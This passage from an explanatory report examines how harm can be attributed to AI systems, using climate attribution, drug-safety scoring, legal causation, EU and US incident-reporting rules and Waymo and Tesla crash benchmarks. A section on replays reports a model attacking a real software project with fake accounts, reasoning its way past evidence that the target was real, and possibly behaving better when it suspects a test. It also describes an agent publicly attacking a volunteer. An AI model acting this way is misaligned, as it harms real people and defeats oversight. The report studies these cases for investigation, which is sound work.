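In the first row, Bob is harmed under the second definition, which lets us hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car. He would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing would in fact have been worse. The manufacturer can use that to justify the decision, and Bob can reply that the car should have alerted him, so they disagree about which options to compare. If a driver in Bob's position could expect no better than a moderate injury, the default level would be 0.5 and he would not have been harmed at all.

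Each paper objects to the other's definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, because the doctor followed them. *Counterfactual harm* uses no treatment as the default in such a case, which gives the expected answer but relies on the analyst to choose the default well.

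The opposite objection, that the definition counts too much as harm, is more serious because it concerns the same freedom to hold facts fixed that lets the Halpern–Pearl test identify the chatbot's script as a cause in the case of the two scripts. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is no rescue, so he would have died whatever the officer did. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed him. A count of AI harms that used this definition would need a rule about which facts analysts may hold fixed, or they could find harm in almost any failure to help.

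### How climate scientists do it

Climate scientists routinely publish attributable fractions. They estimate the probability of a heatwave or flood in today's climate, p₁, and in a climate without human influence, p₀. The "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − p₀/p₁, or (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀. *DADA* (2015) notes that under realistic assumptions this fraction can be read as the probability of necessity.

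In June 2026 the research group World Weather Attribution analysed a record heatwave in western Europe and found that climate change had made the week's hot nights 100 times more likely than two decades earlier (The Straits Times, *Europe’s heatwave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change, scientists say*, 2026). A risk ratio of 100 gives an attributable fraction of 99%. This figure leaves out the effect of earlier warming, because the baseline is the climate of about 2006, which was already warmer than the pre-industrial climate.

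Even with a fraction of 99%, climate change may not have made the heatwave inevitable. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) separates necessary causes, without which an event would not occur, from sufficient causes, which bring it about. If the chance of such hot nights in any year rose from 0.01% to 1%, warming was almost certainly necessary when they occurred, but it was enough to produce them in only about one year in 100. Similarly, the health chatbot may have been necessary for a third of its users' deaths, although its advice was enough to kill only about one in 10,000 of the people who would otherwise have lived.

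Estimating p₀ is hard when an event has rarely or never happened before. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines how far the results depend on assumptions about the rarest temperatures. When the risk ratio is very large, an error in p₀ changes the fraction only slightly. If the hot nights had been five times as likely in the earlier climate as the scientists thought, the fraction would fall only from 99% to 95%. The chatbot's risk ratio is 1.5, so its fraction is much more sensitive to errors. If the true baseline were 25 deaths per 100,000 instead of 20, the fraction would halve, from a third to a sixth.

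Scientists can also extend the calculation from weather to deaths. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimated that 854 cities had 50,391 heat-related deaths from June to August 2026. They calculated this from daily temperatures and the known relationship between temperature and deaths in each city and age group. They then repeated the calculation with temperatures from a climate without human-caused warming, in which Europe would have been about 2.5°C cooler. The difference was 32,619 deaths, or 65% of the total, with an interval of 53% to 73%.

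The share fell to 57% during the worst heat, between 17 June and 1 July, because temperatures that high would have been dangerous even without warming. The share can also be high where few people die. It reached 81% in Estonia, which had a fairly cool summer and few heat deaths, most of which would have been avoided in the cooler climate.

These estimates cover only summer heat, so they don't subtract any deaths from cold that warming may have prevented in winter. People aged 85 and over account for 22,502 of the heat deaths, and the total doesn't show how much longer they would have lived. Barnes and colleagues warn that the share attributed to warming is likely to depend on the climate model.

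Even so, they had advantages that chatbot researchers lack. Thermometers record the exposure every day, and it reaches everyone in a city, so researchers needn't worry that people in poor health chose to be exposed. Long records show how deaths rise with temperature. The comparator, a climate without human-caused warming, is the same from one study to the next, and scientists can use physics to estimate what its temperatures would have been.

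An AI company could reproduce a small part of this by giving a safer version of the chatbot the same messages sent by a user who died, to see whether it would have told him to go to hospital. But his later messages were replies to the original answers, so the replay becomes less realistic with every turn. The replay also can't show whether he would have gone.

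## How much proof of causation is asked for in a single case?

Institutions often have to judge a single suspected case before anyone has studied enough people to calculate a risk ratio. How much proof of causation they require depends on what they will do with the conclusion. A drug regulator may simply open an investigation, whereas a court may order a company to pay millions.

### Scoring a suspected side effect

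When a doctor reports that a medicine may have harmed a patient, an assessor often puts the case into one of six categories from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. For "certain", the timing must be plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the problem, and the problem must ease when the patient stops the drug. The problem must also be a specific, recognised kind of reaction and, if necessary, return when the patient restarts the drug. "Probable" requires only that other explanations are unlikely and that stopping the drug had a reasonable effect. A case is "possible" if the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the problem, and "unlikely" if the timing is improbable and another explanation is plausible. The last two categories are for reports that need more information and reports that nobody can assess.

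These categories leave the assessor to weigh the evidence. Naranjo and colleagues replaced some of that judgement with points in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). Their ten questions give a total between −4 and 13. A score of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". Here they are applied to the man who died of sepsis after the health assistant told him to rest:

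| Question | Yes | No | The man with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Cannot be answered: 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | Cannot be answered: 0 |
| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, the infection: −1 |
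| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent: 0 |
| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent: 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | He asked only once: 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, laboratory tests: +1 |

He scores 2, so the case is "possible". The questions about stopping and restarting can't be answered when the patient has died, which is also true of fatal drug reactions. Advice also has no obvious placebo, and no blood test can detect it. Without those four questions the highest possible score is 8, so a fatal chatbot case could never be "definite", whatever the transcript shows. The transcript adds no points, because the point for objective evidence is for proof that he had sepsis, which nobody disputes.

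The question about other causes works badly for advice. If a drug is suspected of damaging someone's liver, hepatitis is an alternative explanation. But the complaint about the assistant is that its advice kept the man from getting his infection treated, so the infection isn't an alternative explanation in the same sense. Every patient a chatbot wrongly reassures has an illness that could have killed them without the advice, so every such case loses a point on this question and misses the two points for having no other explanation. A better question would be whether anything else kept the man at home.

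The first question can also make attribution circular. Once assessors accept a few early cases as conclusive, every later case gets an extra point, even if the early ones were wrong.

Naranjo and colleagues tested their score on 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they used only the category definitions, and on 83% to 92% when they used the score. Assessors elsewhere have found it harder to agree. Gallagher and colleagues, in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (2011), had seven people assess the same 40 cases with the Naranjo score and with a new flowchart. Kappa was only 0.45 for the score and 0.48 for the flowchart. In 280 assessments with each method, assessors rated 8 reactions "definite" with the score and 125 with the flowchart, so the choice of method could change a count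 of definite drug reactions about fifteenfold.

### Looking for a pattern in the reports

Regulators also search their databases for reactions that people report unusually often with one drug. The usual calculation, called disproportionality analysis, compares shares of reports. Let *a* be the number of reports that link the suspect drug to the reaction and *b* the number of other reports about that drug. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is then

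[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 makes chance an unlikely explanation. The calculation doesn't require figures on how many people took the drug. This is attractive for AI, where companies seldom publish comparable figures, but it also means that the ratio does not measure the risk to a user.

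Suppose a regulator collects complaints about health chatbots. Of the 10,000 complaints about all the other chatbots combined, 100 (1%) are about delayed emergency care.

| Complaints about the assistant | Delayed care | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 980 | 2.0 |
| After a front-page story about one death | 60 | 980 | 5.8 |
| After a price rise instead | 20 | 4,980 | 0.4 |

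The story makes users three times as likely to report a delay, so the ratio almost triples even though the assistant is no more dangerous. Pariente and colleagues (2007) call this notoriety bias and studied how official safety alerts can produce it. The price rise lowers the ratio, because complaints from 4,000 angry customers make the 20 delays a smaller share of all reports.

Drug regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to look at the cases, and it could serve the same purpose for AI. The ratio would be a poor way to rank chatbots by danger, particularly if the reports came from the press.

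### More likely than not

A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, which lawyers commonly take to mean a probability above 50%. The Lipitor claimants had to show what American lawyers call general causation (the drug can cause diabetes) and specific causation (it caused theirs). General causation may be easier to show for bad advice than for a chemical, since advice can clearly persuade some people to stay at home. Most of the argument would then be about what this man would have done without the advice.

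Some courts have used group studies to answer the second question by requiring a risk ratio above 2. Above that level, more than half of the exposed cases are excess cases, provided the exposure never prevents the harm. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, in which families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. The High Court in London took a similar approach in *XYZ v. Schering* (2002), which concerned women who had blood clots while taking newer contraceptive pills. The judge put the risk ratio at about 1.7 compared with older pills, and the women lost. The older pills also cause clots, so the ratio compared with taking no pill would have been considerably higher.

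The objection to the rule follows from Tian and Pearl's bounds. A risk ratio sets only a minimum for the probability of necessity, so a ratio below 2 can't show that causation is unlikely. The ratio can also miss the hastened cases that Greenland and Robins describe.

The rule also produces odd results across a group. If 120 of a chatbot's users died and the ratio is 1.5, the chatbot was necessary for at least 40 deaths, but no family wins. If the ratio is 3, all 120 families could win, although up to 40 of their relatives might have died anyway. A threshold is easier to defend as a check on weak studies, because biased data can easily produce a ratio of 1.3 even when the chatbot has no effect.

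A court need not rely on the group average if it has good evidence about the individual. Suppose the transcript shows that the man had called a taxi to the hospital and cancelled it after reading the assistant's answer. He then looks very different from a user who had always avoided hospitals, and a ratio of 1.5 for the whole group would be a poor reason to reject his family's claim.

Verdicts are unsuitable for counting harms caused by AI, even when courts apply the civil standard correctly. If claimants won 100 cases and the true probability of causation in each was 60%, about 40 of the verdicts would be wrong about the cause.

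Most disputes end before a verdict, and a settlement leaves causation undecided. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million at trial and would spend $3 million on lawyers. Going to trial costs it $5 million on average, so it saves money by settling for less, even if it is sure that its product didn't cause the harm. A company that expects to lose may settle for more to keep its documents out of court. Outsiders who see only that the case has ended can't tell these situations apart.

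When an American judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. So when newspapers report that a case against an AI company "can proceed", nobody has yet tested whether the product caused the harm.

### What AI laws require companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires less proof of causation than the courts do because its immediate result is a report. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The word "indirectly" matters for systems that give advice. If a hospital's triage software puts a patient at the back of the queue,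 a nurse follows its ranking and the patient dies, the death can still meet the definition even though the nurse made the decision.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident or, as Taylor Wessing (2025) puts it, sees "a reasonable likelihood thereof". For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, says providers have at most 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, 10 for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or the most severe incidents. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

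Whether an incident is reported still depends on the provider's own view of its cause. A provider that sees no reasonable likelihood of a link between its system and the harm does not have to report it, so the number of reports will partly measure how readily providers suspect their own products.

The European Commission is supposed to clarify the terms. It published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start date, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, superseded that date. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that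 screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

The delay covers most of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

A separate duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in that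 case but may not require one in future cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

American state laws on frontier AI are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's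 RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, covers similar events and gives developers 72 hours to report them.

Nearly a dozen American states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to a crisis line, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Most of these laws also require companies to publish the total number of referrals or send it to a state agency. Counting referrals requires no causal judgement, which avoids circularity, but it doesn't measure harm. If 10,000 users express suicidal thoughts, a chatbot that recognises 40% of them makes 4,000 referrals, and one that recognises none makes zero. An improved version that recognises 80% makes 8,000, and a careless reader might conclude that the product had become twice as dangerous. In an example Hanson gives, a user wondered about death "but not how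 or when it would happen", and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

Few of these laws would record the man with sepsis:

| Law | What triggers a report | Would it cover his death? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A likely link to a high-risk system | Not if the assistant is an ordinary chatbot |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Perhaps, if the assistant runs on one and the developer hears of the death |
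| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control | No |
| State chatbot laws | A referral to a crisis line | No, as he never mentioned suicide |

Even if the assistant were classified as a medical device, his death might not fall under Article 73. For devices, Article 73 limits the duty to report to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths to the EU's older rules on device safety. That avoids two reports about one death, but a count of AI Act reports alone would miss it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. SB 53 does provide for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but these could not include harms that the law did not require anyone to report.

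### Running the model again

Investigators of AI harms have two kinds of evidence that assessors of drug harms lack. A chatbot or agent can leave a complete record of what it read, wrote and did, and engineers can rerun the same model in the same situation with one thing changed.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Logs might show that a web page contained a hidden instruction, or that an error message never reached the agent. Public incident databases seldom hold such material because much of it is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, they will be gone by the time a family finds the app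 on a phone two months later.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most detailed public example of a replay in October 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The model had described its targets as simulated. One possible explanation was that it mistakenly believed this and would not have carried out the attack if it had known they were real.

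Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with 16 additions it still attacked in every replay. It mostly stopped only after the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 replays.

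The honest-mistake explanation looks weak, because correcting the supposed mistake changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. It can't be ruled out entirely, because the researchers could change the information in front of the model but not the conclusions it drew from it while working, and it often found bad reasons to decide that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The lack of an explicit ban may well have been a second cause in July, since adding one, together with the other additions, prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

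A model in a replay may notice that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason, and they think Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. The original behaviour also wasn't certain to recur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so investigators need many replays to distinguish the effect of a change from chance.

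A replay also tests only the model's side of an event. AISI (2026) says that the July attack caused no real-world harm. The maintainer had refused the code. Rerunning Mythos 5 could not show how often another maintainer would have accepted it, so researchers would have to study maintainers to estimate that.

### Who acted, and why

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) assess a set of incidents in which AI agents broke rules. They rate confidence that an autonomous agent carried out the actions separately from confidence in the explanation. Their table has 16 entries, some of which cover several incidents. Confidence that an agent acted is high in 13 entries, but confidence in the explanation is high in only one, an economic experiment on pricing agents in which researchers could make controlled comparisons.

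Anthropic's account of its own cybersecurity incidents shows why the second rating is usually lower. In July 2026 the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased, though nobody had changed their mind about which models had acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat a model's written reasoning as its account of events, which may be wrong, rather than as proof of a motive.

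Nearly all of these incidents happened in tests or training, where a company knew which model it was running and had the logs. The one case from ordinary use was rated low on both questions. An agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, and its operator was anonymous at the time. Before investigators could ask why the agent had done it, they had to find out whether a person had told it to.

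## What does automated driving show about comparing AI with a human baseline?

Road crashes are probably the easiest AI harm to compare with a human baseline. A crash happens at a known time and place, US companies have to report it, and exposure can be measured in miles for both software and human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They crash much less often than people do, but the size of the difference depends on the baseline, and a carelessly chosen one can make them appear to crash more often.

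### What companies have to report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. A crash qualifies only if the automation was on within the 30 seconds before impact. For driverless cars, the order at first covered almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment in June 2025 brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so a fall in reports after that date wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.

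NHTSA doesn't present the reports as a safety comparison. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the agency's documentation warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, that companies differ in how much they can learn about a crash, and that several reports may describe the same one. Espeland's presentation of NHTSA's data, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), says that "no safety claims are being made". The order also doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers it, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

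Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), had to filter the reports heavily before using them in *Rise of the machines*. The 1,692 records of driverless and supervised vehicles from 2021 to 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes. Removing those, and two more with unusable descriptions, left 736.

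### Building the human benchmark

Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, according to police records. On these figures, Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often than human drivers.

The comparison is unfair because few people call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted only 64 of the 372 crashes as reportable, even with doubtful cases included. With only those crashes counted, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%).

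Waymo instead builds its own benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. To avoid disputes over minor damage, it compares crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag. For injuries of any severity, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police.

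The comparison also depends on whether the human baseline counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that drives like the average person look 74% worse.

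These are the results up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. The intervals here are too narrow because they include chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not uncertainty in the benchmark.

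The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The mileage has grown almost fortyfold since the first paper, but the estimate for injury crashes has hardly changed.

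### How much the benefit depends on the benchmark

The 32% correction is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,023 to 0.68 × 1,023 = 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. If the police instead missed half of all injury crashes, the reduction would be 87%.

The mix of roads can matter more. Without the correction, Waymo's benchmarks should resemble the human injury rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the same four cities, but they do so in only two.

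| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. That probably explains most of the difference, though the two also cover different years. San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,023 expected crashes, so the choice affects the overall result:

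| Benchmark for any injury | Expected crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,023 | 82% |
| Without the under-reporting correction | 696 | 74% |
| With the IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected | 625 | 71% |
| With the IIHS rate and no correction | 425 | 57% |

The last row almost certainly understates Waymo's benefit. It compares every injury alleged against Waymo with only the human crashes that reached the police, and it assumes that downtown San Francisco is no more dangerous than its suburbs. Even so, more than half of the benefit remains. The result keeps its sign under any benchmark that counts the same kind of crash for Waymo and for human drivers, whereas the estimate of German excess deaths changed sign with the reference years.

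Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be injured in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of 64 crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause injury. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless robotaxis add traffic.

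The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If Waymo crashes less than that average, replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but Waymo may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Another option is to compare driverless cars with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often than they did, while Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped driverless operation, crashed considerably more often. Because results can differ this much between companies, one company's result doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

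### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), require a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Hareyan reports that Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot for the third quarter of 2025, compared with a national average of one per 702,000 miles. By those figures, driving with Autopilot would be nine times safer. But Electrek (2025) objects that Tesla counts only crashes that trigger an airbag or another restraint, and that people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The national average covers all roads.

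Outsiders found it hard to correct for this because, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains, police records don't show whether automation was on. Tesla has since published better data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, breaks down North American miles and crashes by type of road. From January to October 2025, cars using supervised Full Self-Driving had 382 major collisions, those that set off an airbag or similar restraint, in 1.9 billion miles. That is one per 5.0 million miles, and its apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparator:

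| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Reduction with Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 0.66 million | 87% |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 0.85 million | 83% |
| Newer Teslas driven manually | 1.97 million | 61% |
| The same newer Teslas, on Full Self-Driving's mix of roads | 2.54 million | 49% |

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports the US average in the first row. The last row comes from multiplying the manual crash rate on each type of road by the miles that Full Self-Driving drove there. Highways made up 63% of those miles but 46% of the manual ones. At manual rates, the supervised miles would have produced about 752 major collisions. The actual number was 382, which is 49% fewer. No row supports the claim of "10x safer" that Tesla's chief financial officer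 reportedly made, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman thinks nothing useful follows from the figures in Tesla's November 2025 safety report. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so almost any new car would be safer. The US average also includes crashes in which a vehicle was towed but no airbag fired, which Tesla leaves out of its count. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on in the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Drivers may also choose the system when driving is easy, and it reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, when driving is riskier.

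Tesla accepts that limitations in its US average could make it too high or too low, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" because it also appears in a comparison with manually driven Teslas that use the same sensors. That comparison addresses the objections about old and towed cars, but not the objection about the choice of easy miles, because sorting miles by road type doesn't separate a clear afternoon from a foggy night. In its European submission, Tesla says the results should be read as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

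Hidden differences would have to be large to explain the entire 49% gap, but these could be large enough. A driver who takes over as the situation becomes difficult and crashes six seconds later adds a crash to the manual total. Supervised Full Self-Driving therefore plausibly reduces crashes, but the size of the reduction is unknown. Any reduction would come from the software and an attentive person together, so it is weak evidence of how the software would drive alone.

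Mismatched baselines can also bias comparisons against Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. It compared this with one minor collision per 229,000 miles for Tesla drivers and one crash per 500,000 miles for the average American, which put the robotaxis' crash rate at four or eight times the human rate. But companies must report minor crashes that human drivers often leave unreported. By the same method, Waymo's 372 crashes in 50 million miles are one every 134,000 miles, almost four times the average American's rate. These comparisons can't establish that Tesla's robotaxis are worse than human drivers, though they may well be.

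### Involved, at fault or liable

When another driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the federal data record it as an automated vehicle crash. Such crashes are common. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes, across all companies, that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Jang found that automated vehicles rear-ended others about once for every eight times others rear-ended them. Human drivers rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended.

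Counting only at-fault crashes would increase Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Its cars were or may have been the main contributor in 10 of their 64 driverless crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. If human drivers are mainly responsible for half of the crashes they are in, their rate is 2.03 per million miles. Waymo's rate is then 90% lower, compared with 68% lower when all crashes are counted.

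The figure for at-fault crashes is less trustworthy, because someone has to assign fault and the company writes the description of the crash. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Although it was instructed to consider only the contact, its answers still tended to follow the company's account.

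Counting only the crashes where a robotaxi is at fault can also miss harm that its software causes. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the driver behind may well be legally at fault, even though the crash would not have happened with an ordinary driver in front. A count of all crashes would include it. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. The smaller reduction is consistent with some unusual braking, though there is no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit cars driven by people.

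Even a count of all crashes omits some that a robotaxi may have caused. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, such as when a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it. It does so because police data don't count untouched vehicles either, and this keeps the comparison fair.

A third approach is to compare insurance claims. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo doesn't decide alone whether a claim is recorded, which is an advantage of this measure. But claims depend on whether people file them and how insurers settle them, and they leave out injuries for which nobody holds Waymo liable.

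The count of all crashes is the best of the three measures for judging whether robotaxis make roads safer. It doesn't require anyone to judge individual crashes, and if other drivers are just as careless around robotaxis as around human drivers, their mistakes affect both sides of the comparison. Fault and liability are more useful to an engineer looking for mistakes in the software or a court deciding who should pay.

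### What the data can say about deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over its 50 million miles. It was in none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have been in none about one time in three.

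At 271 million miles, the expected number rises to 6, and researchers would need to see no more than one to be confident that Waymo's rate was lower. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough for a significant result. It reports only a combined count of three crashes with serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, chance could explain the difference from 6. The expected number is also probably lower than 6, since Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slower streets. If they halved the risk of a fatal crash, researchers would need more than a billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

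The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that there are fewer deaths too, but doesn't prove it, because software could avoid most ordinary crashes and still make rare fatal mistakes.

### What other uses of AI lack

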